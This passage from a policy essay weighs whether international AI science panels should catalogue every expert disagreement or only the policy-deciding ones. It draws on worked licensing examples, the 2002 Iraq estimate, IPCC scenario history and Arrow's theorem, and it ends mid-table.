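In the licensing example, a panel might drop the dispute between experts who put the probability of serious harm at 30% and experts who put it at 90%, because both estimates favour licensing at a burden of 10. Suppose, though, that the panel took the figure of 10 from a study of large economies, and the burden in this country is 20. The threshold for licensing then rises from about 22% to about 44%, and the government should license only if it believes the experts who say 90%. Its officials probably know their own compliance costs better than the panel does, but they could spot the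 mistake quickly only if the report mentioned the dispute.

Researchers also use disagreements to choose what to work on, including some disagreements that hardly matter to a licensing decision. A defender of crux-focused reports can reply that a laboratory planning its next five years is also a decision-maker, so these disagreements are cruxes for the laboratory. That seems right, but if decisions about research funding and hiring count, nearly every serious disagreement is a crux for somebody, and reporting only cruxes no longer shortens the report.

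The benefits of accountability take longer to appear. Even if no current policy depended on the gap between AI forecasting specialists and superforecasters in the Safety Report's pilot study, a published series of such forecasts would eventually show which group was better at forecasting, and governments could use that when choosing the next experts. Some people also read reports years after publication. One report in Doemeland and Trevino's data had 544 downloads in its third year, more than in its first two years combined.

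It is harder to say whether a full record makes readers trust a panel. Tucker and colleagues, who criticised the UN Panel for smoothing over its members' differences, evidently think that visible dissent would make it more credible. Readers who know how rarely 40 experts agree have reason to distrust a report in which they appear to. But other readers may take dissent as a sign that the experts don't know enough to justify any policy.

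### Does reporting disagreement do harm?

Reporting expert disagreement may reduce support for action. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) report a survey experiment that varied how certain the science appeared, in which even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy.

Most related experiments tell people how much scientists agree rather than how much they disagree. One, with 10,527 participants in 27 countries, presented the scientific consensus that human-caused climate change is real. The message reduced misperceptions of that consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and worry rose by about 0.05, which is compatible with no effect. The message did not directly increase support for public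 action. Similarly, in an American experiment, telling people the exact extent of agreement led more of them to believe that climate change was under way and human-caused, but did not make them more convinced that policy was necessary or more willing to donate money.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) is more positive and concludes that highlighting consensus increases support for public action. In the model it tests, people first correct their estimate of how far scientists agree, which slightly changes what they believe and how much they worry. Those changes then predict support. The results conflict less than they seem to, because an experiment can find no direct effect on support even when a small indirect effect exists. But if beliefs move by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, the resulting change in support is probably very small.

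These findings don't transfer easily to AI. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing climate change, so a message that makes them look divided misleads the public. Field's respondents, by contrast, were divided about whether catastrophic AI risks are overstated. If an accurate account of that split made a government less keen on a policy, the government would be responding to the evidence. A neutral panel should avoid giving a false picture of what experts think, but it is hard to see why it should count this response as harm.

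*False balance* is the best-known way of creating such a picture. An article from the University of Southern California (USC Dornsife) explains that giving opposing voices equal exposure can lead people to think that experts agree less than they do. A comprehensive catalogue runs this risk if it gives every view one paragraph. A crux-focused report also runs it, perhaps more so, because the test for a crux ignores how many experts hold each view. Suppose that 95 experts put the probability of serious harm from open-weight models at 50%, and five put it at 5%. With a licensing burden of 10, the two estimates lead to different policies, so the dispute goes near the front of the report. Unless the panel also states how many experts hold each view, a minister will probably picture two camps of similar size.

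Readers can also use information about who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three small experiments with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Everyone read about a scientific claim and then about a critic who disagreed with it. The researchers varied whether the critic had relevant expertise and whether the critic had a vested interest. In all three experiments, people trusted the original expert more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Since every participant read about some disagreement, the experiments can't show how much reporting disagreement lowers trust and belief compared with reporting none. They do suggest that a panel can limit any such loss by describing the dissenters' expertise.

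These experiments each measured how the public reacted to a single dispute. None tested officials or varied the number of disagreements people read about, so the claim that long lists of disagreements do harm goes beyond the evidence.

### Putting cruxes first or leaving the rest out

A long list could still do harm by using up readers' attention. Suppose a catalogue contains 40 disagreements, four of which are cruxes for a minister who reads only ten. If the order is random, the minister will find one crux on average and has a 30% chance of finding none. If the panel puts the four cruxes first, the minister will read them all, and deleting the other 36 disagreements would not help this minister further.

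So readers' limited attention is a much clearer reason to order a report well than to leave disagreements out. Leaving them out has an advantage if the report's length stops people from opening it, or if journalists are likely to present a minor dissent from page 200 as a scandal, and both are possible.

The time and money needed to produce a full record are probably a better reason. The UN Panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, and documenting minor disputes leaves its members less time for major ones. Printing and translation also cost money. The United Nations review puts the Secretariat's direct costs for meetings and reports at more than $360 million in 2024, excluding research and drafting. But a panel that has examined a dispute and judged it irrelevant to policy has already done most of the work, and writing a sentence to record the dispute and the reason for that judgement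 would take little more.

In the UN General Assembly's March 2026 resolution, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*, governments requested "more focused and user-oriented" reporting on UN mandates that would also keep "comprehensive coverage of important issues". Cuts have been modest so far. In July 2026, the Secretariat gave delegates a preliminary estimate that its review of reports could save about 700,000 words this year, or about 62 average-length reports.

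Readers are partly responsible for the growing volume of reports. At a meeting of the United Nations' *Informal Ad hoc Working Group on UN80 initiative*, Costa Rica's delegate said that the reporting burden was growing largely because member states kept requesting new reports. A panel that reported only decision-changing disagreements would presumably face similar requests from every government whose favourite topic it had dropped.

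### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

Experts' recorded dissent made little difference before the Iraq war. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, which pools their judgements, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence too weak to support that conclusion. The Energy Department agreed with the majority about the programme, but thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying, a major piece of evidence, were probably not part of it. Congress voted to authorise war less than two weeks after the estimate was completed.

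The estimate ran to about 90 pages. The State Department bureau's main dissent appeared at the end of the key judgements, a summary of about five pages, and the opening paragraph pointed readers to it. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but it did so in an annex some 60 pages after the passage it disputed. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing congressional aides responsible for the classified copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary.

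The uranium dissent shows that recording a disagreement where readers won't see it can do little to help. The nuclear dissent is a weaker example, because anyone who finished the summary would have seen it. It also may not have been decisive for most members, since the agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which many members considered reason enough for war. The estimate's length alone doesn't explain why few members read it, because they could read the classified text only under secure conditions.

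The agencies had good reason to include the lesser dissents. The uranium claim was not among the key judgements, so a panel that applied the crux test in October 2002 might well have dropped the disagreement about it. Three months later President George W. Bush used the claim in his State of the Union address. The annex did not prevent this, but investigators later used it to establish that government analysts had doubted the claim before the war.

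The agencies also tried leaving out dissent, in an unclassified paper they released to the public that same month. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name the agencies that disagreed and left out the State Department bureau's view of the nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. A crux-focused report ought to have kept the nuclear dispute and put it near the front, so this paper isn't a fair test of that approach. But it shows what can go wrong when the people who wrote the majority view also decide which dissents the public needs to know about.

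### Small ministries and long reports

The best argument for brevity may be that long reports burden governments with few analysts more than others. Suppose an analyst needs 20 working days to find what matters for national policy in a comprehensive catalogue. That is less than 0.1% of a year's work for a ministry with 100 analysts, but between 4% and 5% for a ministry with two, who probably also cover telecommunications and data protection. The smaller ministry will reasonably skip the catalogue. If the panel does the filtering once for everyone, the smaller ministry saves the most relative to its resources.

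There is little direct evidence on how much of a burden reading reports places on governments. In the United Nations review, Guterres observes that governments often have to consult many UN offices when they draft mandates, and that this is especially hard on smaller delegations. That burden is similar, but it comes from gathering information rather than reading reports.

A small ministry also has the most to lose if the panel filters badly. A large government that suspects an omission can ask its own scientists, and it probably has a national academy that offers advice unprompted. A government with two analysts may have no other source. If the panel chose which disagreements to report with large economies in mind, the list may contain little that a small ministry can use, particularly since governments have different powers. A short list is therefore fairer only if it covers the decisions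 that small governments face.

AI tools may narrow the gap in capacity. Al Khourdajie describes chatbots that answer questions about IPCC reports and the International Energy Agency's annual outlook, and warns that such tools can oversimplify findings or misrepresent sources. Models have improved considerably since that essay appeared in September 2025. A ministry with two analysts can now have a model search a long catalogue for disputes that bear on a draft law, and its analysts can then check the handful of passages it returns. This weakens the fairness argument against long reports, but only if the panel has published the minor disputes.

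## Choosing which decisions and options count

A panel that reports only cruxes must first settle which options governments are choosing between, because a disagreement is a crux only relative to a set of options. Critics can object that this is a political act. If the choice of options makes some policies more likely than others, a list of cruxes will reflect political choices even when every sentence in it is true.

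### Adding monitoring to the licensing example

In the licensing example, the government chose between licensing open-weight models and doing nothing. Suppose an official now suggests monitoring. Developers could release models freely, but a public team would watch for misuse and respond quickly. Monitoring costs 0.5 and halves any harm.

| Option | Expected cost if serious harm would cost 30 | Expected cost if serious harm would cost 60 | Expected cost now |
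|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Monitor | 6.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| License | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Monitoring is now the best choice by a small margin. The severity question, which had no value when the government had two options, has also become a crux. If serious harm would cost 30, the government should monitor, and if it would cost 60, the government should license. Settling the question first brings the expected cost down to the average of 6.5 and 10, which is 8.25. The answer is therefore worth 9.5 − 8.25 = 1.25, although no expert has changed their mind and the government has the same aims as before. (The harm question loses a little value, falling from 6 to 5.5, because the government now has a slightly cheaper choice if it can't find out the answer.)

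Including monitoring as an option also adds a dispute about how much harm it prevents. Monitoring beats licensing only if it prevents more than about 47% of the harm, so an expert who says 40% and an expert who says 60% support different policies. That dispute is irrelevant to a report that only compares licensing with doing nothing.

A panel that leaves monitoring off its list therefore also removes two disagreements. It can truthfully write that the severity of harm does not affect the choice between licensing and doing nothing. A minister who reads this will probably choose licensing, without learning that the experts who expect lower losses have given her a reason to monitor instead.

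Some options can be left out harmlessly. A total ban that cost 40 and prevented all harm would always be worse than licensing at a cost of 10, so omitting it would change neither the best policy nor the cruxes. Adding options can also remove cruxes. If a better monitoring scheme cost 2 and prevented 90% of the harm, it would be the best choice at either level of severity, and resolving the severity question would again have no value. Governments can also add options themselves, although small ministries are less likely to.

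Choosing which options to include favours some policies often enough to matter, but not always. Whether a list of cruxes is political depends on whether "political" refers to consequences or motives. Leaving out monitoring has political consequences because licensing puts most of the burden on developers, while monitoring uses public money and leaves half the harm with its victims. But the panel may have left monitoring out only because none of its members had worked on it.

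### Honest brokers and neutral panels

One response is to list more options. Roger Pielke (2007) gives roughly this advice in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of a book on how scientists advise governments. Pielke, then an environmental studies professor at the University of Colorado, describes four roles for scientists. Pure scientists stay out of policy, and science arbiters answer factual questions from decision-makers. Issue advocates try to narrow the choice, often to a single policy. Honest brokers try to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. *SERIES*, Pielke's later online introduction to these roles, gives the example of travel websites, which show people where they could go and leave the decision to them.

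Pielke also warns against *stealth issue advocacy*, in which experts promote a policy while presenting themselves as pure scientists or arbiters. A panel would fit this description if it knew about monitoring but quietly compared only licensing with doing nothing. If it had never thought of monitoring, it would be a poor broker but not an advocate. Pielke thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant.

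In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith compares an honest broker with no agenda to a unicorn. He also notes that Pielke recommends broad committees as a safeguard but accuses the IPCC, which is already one, of stealth advocacy. This is a fair criticism of relying on committees, but it weakens the advice about options less, because an expert with an agenda can still suggest a good policy that everyone else has missed.

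Widening the list also creates problems. If a government can adopt or reject each of six measures, it has 64 possible packages, and the panel has to limit how many it considers. An extra option can also do harm if the panel misjudges it. Suppose the panel tells the government that monitoring halves the harm, when it prevents only a fifth. The government chooses monitoring and faces an expected cost of 0.5 + 14.4 = 14.9, which is 4.9 more than with licensing. Leaving out a monitoring scheme that did halve the harm would have raised its expected cost by only 0.5.

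The IPCC has faced this question for longer than any other panel. During its first assessment, completed in 1990, the panel also debated possible responses to climate change. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), some developing countries feared that Western dominance of climate science would let Western countries dictate climate policy. Governments moved treaty drafting to a separate negotiating committee. Beck and Mahony (2018) recount in *The politics of anticipation* that the IPCC then described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

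The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown question the claim to neutrality in that phrase in *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (announced in Brown 2017). They find the claim extremely misleading and think that misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's image. They look for a defensible meaning of "neutral" that matches what the panel really does, and they don't want it to start recommending policies. *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a chapter on the IPCC, draws on their work to describe a panel that tells governments that action is needed and that they have a range of options.

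A panel can avoid recommending any of the options it discusses, but it can't be as neutral about which options to discuss if it wants to be relevant, because evidence is relevant only when it bears on a decision. Beck and Mahony's *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* cites a similar argument that anyone who determines what is relevant gives up some of the disinterest expected of a scientist. The UN Panel on AI has a slightly easier task here than the IPCC, because its mandate calls for it to be relevant and not prescriptive but omits the word "neutral".

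### How carbon removal entered climate scenarios

The history of climate scenarios shows how an option can become standard without any panel recommending it. In 2006 the IPCC decided to commission new emissions scenarios from outside modelling teams, which let it keep assessing research rather than producing it. The teams would work from a few pathways, each defined by how much extra energy greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, measured in watts per square metre.

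Beck and Mahony describe a dispute at an expert meeting in September 2007 over whether the lowest pathway should be 2.9 watts or 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, so it arguably did not represent the research. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that excluding it would itself be "policy prescriptive", because doing so would remove that future and the policies leading to it from scientific assessment and political consideration.

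A special committee then checked whether the 2.6 pathway was technically sound and whether other teams could reproduce it. Four teams did, including Europe's two main ones, which took part through an EU-funded project. Every version depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which energy companies burn crops that have absorbed carbon dioxide, capture the gas and bury it. BECCS was untested at anything near the required scale. The pathway passed the committee's review, which focused on logic and calculations, whereas the IPCC's earlier scenarios had put more weight on whether a future was socially plausible.

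By the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, completed in 2014, carbon removal had become a normal part of such scenarios. Chatham House counts 116 scenarios in that report consistent with limiting warming to 2°C, and 101 of them involved carbon removal. Beck and Mahony argue that the 2.6 pathway made the 2°C target look achievable, helped to justify the 2015 Paris Agreement and brought BECCS into political debate. Social scientists call this sort of unacknowledged steering "de facto governance", according to SWP (2025), a German policy institute.

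The new option affected which disagreements seemed to matter. For a government aiming at 2°C, it became important to know how much land the crops would need and whether the technology would work at scale. Beck and Mahony write that changes in behaviour and in how societies are organised received little attention, partly because the models used a carbon price as the main driver. According to research they cite, if people can remove carbon later, countries with high emissions today have to cut less now, and future generations bear more of the burden.

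Models can narrow the options without anyone discussing it. New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* summarises a 2024 paper's argument that the IPCC, in trying not to prescribe policy, has ended up prescribing a single global carbon price. Nearly all the models in the IPCC's scenario analysis assume that any departure from such a price is inefficient. If an economist thinks that regulation or public investment would work better, these models rule out her view by assumption. A panel that used them to look for decision-changing disagreements would find that her disagreement with other economists makes no difference to the decision.

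Beck and Mahony give good evidence that the choice of scenarios had political significance, but weaker evidence that it changed what governments did. Their historical account can't show what would have happened at Paris without the 2.6 pathway. Policymakers, particularly in the EU, had already been asking for low-emission scenarios, so the influence ran in both directions. The modellers also had a non-political reason to include BECCS, because the few 2°C scenarios with little or no carbon removal cost substantially more.

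Excluding BECCS would not have been neutral either. The Oxford Martin School proposes leaving such techniques out of the IPCC's mitigation scenarios until there is better evidence that they are available and viable. That standard is reasonable, but most of the modelled pathways to 2°C, and all of those to 1.5°C, need BECCS on a massive scale. If the IPCC removed those pathways, many readers would conclude that the 1.5°C target was out of reach, which is also a politically powerful message. The IPCC could at least have been more open about the assumption. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who later co-chaired one of its working groups, acknowledged that the 2014 report included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way".

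### The country groups that governments removed

Even the labels on a chart can affect which policies governments consider. In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. The draft sorted countries into four World Bank income groups. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the authors defended the groups by saying that researchers widely use income and that, of the indicators the authors had assessed, it best predicts emissions.

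Some developing countries objected that assigning countries to groups by their income at one moment biases the results, and that income doesn't reflect a country's history of emissions. Third World Resurgence reports a further complaint, that the groups broke with the IPCC's longstanding practice. These are real questions of method that a statistician with no interest in climate negotiations could have raised.

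The groups also mattered for the treaty that governments were due to agree the following year. Ritter (2014), in *UN climate report balances science and politics*, explains that the United States and other industrialised countries wanted to end the simple division between developed and developing countries, so that China, India and Brazil would face stricter demands than poorer states. Some developing countries suspected the rich ones of trying to avoid their own responsibilities, and wanted the graphs to keep the two categories used in the treaty talks. Both versions of a chart could be entirely accurate, but readers are less likely to consider separate demands on emerging economies if it shows two groups rather than four. Using two groups also hides how little the poorest countries emit, as the authors pointed out.

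After three days of talks failed to produce agreement, the governments deleted the figures that used income groups, another that divided emissions by region, and the related text. Some delegates wanted the summary to keep its references to the chapters containing this material, but other governments opposed this, and the references were also deleted. The deletions also removed a comparison between the emissions a country produces and the emissions caused by what it consumes, which had little to do with the disagreement. The IPCC (2014) lists 13 delegations, including India and Saudi Arabia, that recorded reservations about the income groups.

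The climate scientist Chris Field, who co-chaired another part of the assessment, told Ritter that scientists can add findings to a summary or remove them, but governments can only remove them. This is a reason not to solve the option-set problem by letting governments supply the options. Governments may have more right than scientists to decide what is politically possible, but they have reasons to keep inconvenient options off the list.

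Howard (2014) makes clear in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* that the full report survived, so anyone who knew where to look could still find the data. That is one reason to keep a complete record behind a selective summary. Howard also quotes David Victor, a lead author, who observed that almost none of the 38,000 review comments had hinted at the coming fight over country labels. An AI panel likewise can't expect to foresee every political consequence of its categories.

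The parallel with AI has limits. The Berlin dispute was about how to present data, not which expert disagreements to report, and governments can't delete passages from either AI assessment. An AI panel chooses its own categories, which protects it from vetoes but also means it may never hear from the governments whose options those categories hide.

### What a comprehensive catalogue leaves out

Defenders of crux-focused reports have a strong reply, which is that compiling a comprehensive catalogue also requires selection. *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice* (Elabbar, 2023) treats assessment as a kind of curation. The comparison is apt, since even a very large museum leaves out most of the world's objects.

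Choosing a catalogue's scope excludes some entries before anyone starts writing. The AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, and researchers do the same in smaller projects. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias. A very broad collection may only postpone the selection. Jackson and colleagues describe the MIT AI Risk Repository as large and diverse, with many overlapping entries, and write that current modelling methods cannot handle so many variables. Anyone who wants to use the repository for modelling therefore has to choose which entries to keep.

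Chapter headings also affect which decisions and options a report considers. At the IPCC, governments approve the chapter outline before the authors start writing. An AI panel could put a dispute about AI tutors under education, child safety or productivity, and would probably ask different experts in each case. Those experts might not agree on what the dispute was about. A specialist in child safety may want to know what pupils tell the tutor, while an economist may care mainly about their exam results.

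The catalogue also needs a threshold for what counts as a serious view. The IPCC assesses published and peer-reviewed research. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the AI Safety Report doesn't require peer review. The report's authors judge whether a source is good enough by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses methods, limitations and opposing views. This makes sense in a field where a paper can be out of date before peer review ends, but it gives the authors a lot of discretion.

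Thresholds that look technical can exclude policies too. In Berlin, Saint Lucia and several other countries asked about the most ambitious scenarios, which kept greenhouse gases below 430 parts per million. The authors replied that only two studies had produced such scenarios, and that their models were incompatible with the report's database. Low-lying island states have an obvious interest in these scenarios, but few could pay for a modelling team. Whether a view counts as serious can therefore depend on who pays for the research. The 2.6 pathway had faced a similar difficulty when only one modelling group supported it, and EU funding helped to overcome that.

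The monitoring example suggests that this kind of selection is in some ways less political than choosing options, and in other ways only less visibly political. A catalogue is less political than a list of cruxes in two respects. It would include the dispute about whether serious harm would cost 30 or 60 even if nobody had thought of monitoring. Panel members can also apply a threshold such as "two published studies" without knowing which policy it will help, which makes it harder to bend towards a policy they already favour.

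But the catalogue would include the dispute about how much harm monitoring prevents only if somebody had studied monitoring. If funders had paid only for research on licensing, both kinds of report would omit that dispute, and the gap would be harder to notice in a catalogue presented as comprehensive. If a crux-focused report prints the options it compared, an official who sees only licensing and doing nothing can write back and ask about monitoring. A report that omits the options depends on them just as much, but nobody can tell, so I would count a bare list of cruxes as the worst of the three designs.

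Readers can often allow for a selective account if they know who made the selection and why. Smith recalls a 2003 conference at which two senior congressional staff members, a Republican and a Democrat, were asked where they turned first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They explained that lobbyists knew the subject and set out both sides, and that a lobbyist who misled them would lose their trust. This is only an anecdote, and lobbyists can mislead people without saying anything false. But the staff members knew whose interests their advisers represented, which readers of a scientific assessment often don't know.

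Visible choices attract more objections. In Berlin, several developing countries wanted to delete a statement that keeping greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million would mean cutting emissions by 40% to 70% by 2050. They called the figures prescriptive, while some developed countries called them descriptive. The delegates eventually kept the figures and added the cuts required for two less demanding levels, 500 and 550 parts per million.

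## Why governments differ on which disagreements matter

Even a panel that lists policy options fairly has to decide whose options to list. Two governments can accept the same evidence and still need different disagreements settled, partly because they weigh harms and benefits differently. They also differ in which policies they have the power to carry out, and in circumstances such as their citizens' languages, their industries and how much they depend on foreign AI models.

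### How governments weigh harms and benefits

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that jurisdictions have "divergent regulatory philosophies" and that some countries' AI laws contradict one another. Changing the licensing example slightly shows how different values can produce different cruxes. A second government might face the same licensing burden of 10 and believe the same experts, but give harm from misuse half as much weight. It would count serious harm as a loss of 15 or 30, where the first government counted 30 or 60. Unlicensed release would then have an expected loss of 0.4 × 22.5 = 9, which is less than the burden of 10, so the second government wouldn't license. If it learned that the harm would be at the high end, the expected loss would rise to 12 and it would license. The severity question is therefore a crux for the second government but not for the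 first, although they agree on every fact.

Values can also make a disagreement irrelevant. A government that treats privacy as a right, and refuses to trade it for other benefits, will reject mass surveillance however well it works. Disagreement about whether AI surveillance reduces crime therefore won't change that government's decision, but it may change the decision of a government willing to make the trade. The UN Panel notes that some jurisdictions have robust privacy and data protection laws. It also cites an analysis that found human rights considerations guided more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

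Readers of the Panel's own report have different priorities. The Swedish researchers who criticised it wanted more on the harms of existing systems. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, praises the report for putting the Global South at the centre of governance, but calls for more attention to publicly available computing power, export controls on chips, and the electricity and water that AI uses. Neither the researchers nor the commentary represents a government, but a panel would report different disagreements depending on which of them it followed.

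### What each government is able to do

Few governments have much power over how companies build AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Experts disagree about how much computing power a developer can use before the model becomes dangerous, and the answer could change what the American or Chinese government requires of developers. A government without such developers can't regulate training abroad, but it can choose which models its hospitals buy, so it is more likely to need to know whether finished models are safe.

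A country's power over AI doesn't always match its size. The UN Panel lists steps in the AI supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. One such company is ASML, a Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government can restrict exports of these machines and India and Brazil can't, so whether such restrictions slow AI development may be a crux for the Dutch government but not for the Indian government. The European Union can require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in its market to report serious incidents, and few companies will give up a market of that size to avoid reporting. If a small state passed the same law, some providers might leave.

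The UN Panel also cites a UN Trade and Development count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government outside the negotiations cannot choose how an agreement will define a dangerous model, so resolving a dispute about that definition would not yet change its decisions. But these countries can still pass their own laws, such as restrictions on chatbots in schools. The count also predates the first Global Dialogue, where all 193 UN member states could speak.

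Lacking a power can greatly change how much a disagreement matters to a government. Suppose the original government can't license open-weight models, because its citizens can easily download them from abroad. It can still set up the monitoring scheme, which has a lower expected cost than doing nothing. Answering the harm question is now worth only 0.3, compared with 5.5 when the government could also license, because the most the government can gain from the answer is a 60% chance of saving the 0.5 that monitoring costs.

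### Languages, jobs and foreign models

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers and evaluators cover only a small fraction of them. AI models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A government whose citizens mostly use English can probably rely on safety tests in English. An East African government may let banks use a chatbot only if those results also hold in local languages. Safeguards may also miss local forms of crime, such as scams that use mobile money platforms.

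Public services also affect which disagreements matter to a government. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The UN Panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that treated the patients who needed it. Specialists may disagree about how accurately such a system detects the disease, and the answer should matter to a country with enough clinics to treat patients. In a country without them, even a perfect system would prevent little blindness, so resolving the disagreement would not change whether the government should buy one.

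The UN Panel reports that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be true, but some of the contrast may be between groups of workers rather than between countries. The American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and the Safety Report also cites American research that found no relationship between AI and overall employment.

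Differences between countries' tax systems are a firmer reason to expect that different disagreements will change their governments' decisions. The UN Panel warns that a shift of income from workers to a few companies could cause fiscal problems for governments that rely on taxing labour. A finance ministry that depends on payroll taxes therefore has a reason to follow the economists' dispute about wages, but an oil-rich state may not have that reason.

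How much a country would lose from an AI policy depends partly on its reliance on foreign AI. A country that uses open-weight models can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer can't withdraw access. But the UN Panel notes that developers can't monitor how people use these models or intervene when someone misuses them. A government that relies on such models therefore has more to lose from restricting them, but may also face more harm if it doesn't.

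### When licensing costs 20

Suppose licensing imposes a burden of 20 on a government like this, because its hospitals and software firms would have to replace every open-weight model whose developer didn't apply for a licence. The rest of the original example is unchanged. Unlicensed release has an expected cost of 18, so the government starts without licences.

If the government settles the harm question first, it has a 40% chance of learning that release enables serious harm. In that case, it licenses the models at a cost of 20, because serious harm would cost 45 on average. Otherwise, it leaves them unlicensed and loses nothing. Settling the question first lowers its expected cost from 18 to 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the answer is worth 10.

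If it settles the severity question instead, it learns that unlicensed release has an expected cost of either 12 or 24. It would not require licences in the first case, but would require them in the second, at a cost of 20. Its expected cost falls from 18 to 16, so the answer is worth 2. The same answer was worth nothing to the government with a burden of 10.

The answer to the harm question could change both governments' decisions, leading the one with a burden of 10 to drop its licences and the one with a burden of 20 to introduce them.

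The government that gives misuse half as much weight, and faces a burden of 10, makes exactly the same choices as the government with a burden of 20. The licensing burden and the weighted harm from misuse are both half as large for it, so the comparison between them comes out the same way whatever it learns. But the harm question is worth 5 to this government and the severity question 1, while they are worth 10 and 2 to the other. Nobody could tell from the two governments' policies that the questions are worth twice as much to one of them.

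### A majority vote on what comes first

A panel that wants a single ranking might ask governments to rank the disagreements themselves and then follow the majority. Take three disagreements: whether AI is reducing the hiring of young workers ("jobs"), whether safety tests in English carry over to other languages ("languages"), and whether releasing open-weight models enables serious harm ("open models"). Three governments rank them as follows:

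| Government | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jobs | Languages | Open models |
| B | Languages | Open models | Jobs |
| C | Open models | Jobs | Languages |

Governments A and C rank jobs above languages, A and B rank languages above open models, and B and C rank open models above jobs. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the panel puts first, two of the three governments would prefer the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

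The panel could vote between two disagreements and then between the winner and the third, but whoever set the order of the votes would decide the result. Open models come first if the panel starts with jobs and languages, while jobs come first if it starts with languages and open models.

Three governments can rank three disagreements in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce such a cycle. If all 216 were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be under 6%, although it grows with more governments and more disagreements. Governments don't choose their rankings at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a panel would face the problem.

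### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that governments might submit.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
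- If every government ranks one disagreement above another, the combined ranking does too.
- There is no government whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.
- The order of any two disagreements depends only on how governments rank those two.

The theorem means that no method based only on governments' rankings will work well in every case. A panel can still produce a sensible ranking in some cases. If all three governments put open models first, for example, the panel can too. The theorem doesn't apply to a panel that ranks disagreements by its own criteria, such as how many people a harm could affect, although governments may object to those criteria.

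Similar preferences can also prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that majority voting always gives an ordering when an odd number of voters judge the alternatives along one common scale, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from their favourite. For example, governments might care only about how soon a harm could arrive, with some most concerned about next year and others about the 2030s. The UN has an odd number of members, 193, but governments that differ in their values, powers and languages probably don't judge every disagreement on one scale.

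A panel could instead relax the last of Arrow's conditions and award points for each position, as Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. This invites tactical voting, an objection to which Borda reportedly replied that he intended his method for honest people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, three voters rank four alternatives, with four points for first place and one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10, but if the one voter who prefers A dishonestly moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9.

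Grades may work better. Governments could call each disagreement "decisive", "useful" or "irrelevant", and the panel could rank the disagreements by their middle grade. If A, B and C each grade their first choice "decisive", their second "useful" and their third "irrelevant", all three disagreements get a middle grade of "useful" and tie, which seems fair. But governments need to mean roughly the same thing by "decisive". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if their standards for a grade vary widely, a close variant of Arrow's result applies.

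### Adding up what governments would gain

Rankings also leave out how much each answer is worth. A panel could try to include this by adding up the value of information for every government. Suppose settling disagreement X is worth 6 to one government and 1 to another, while settling disagreement Y is worth 2 and 4:

| Disagreement | Government 1 | Government 2 | Total | Total with Government 2's scale doubled |
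|---|---|---|---|---|
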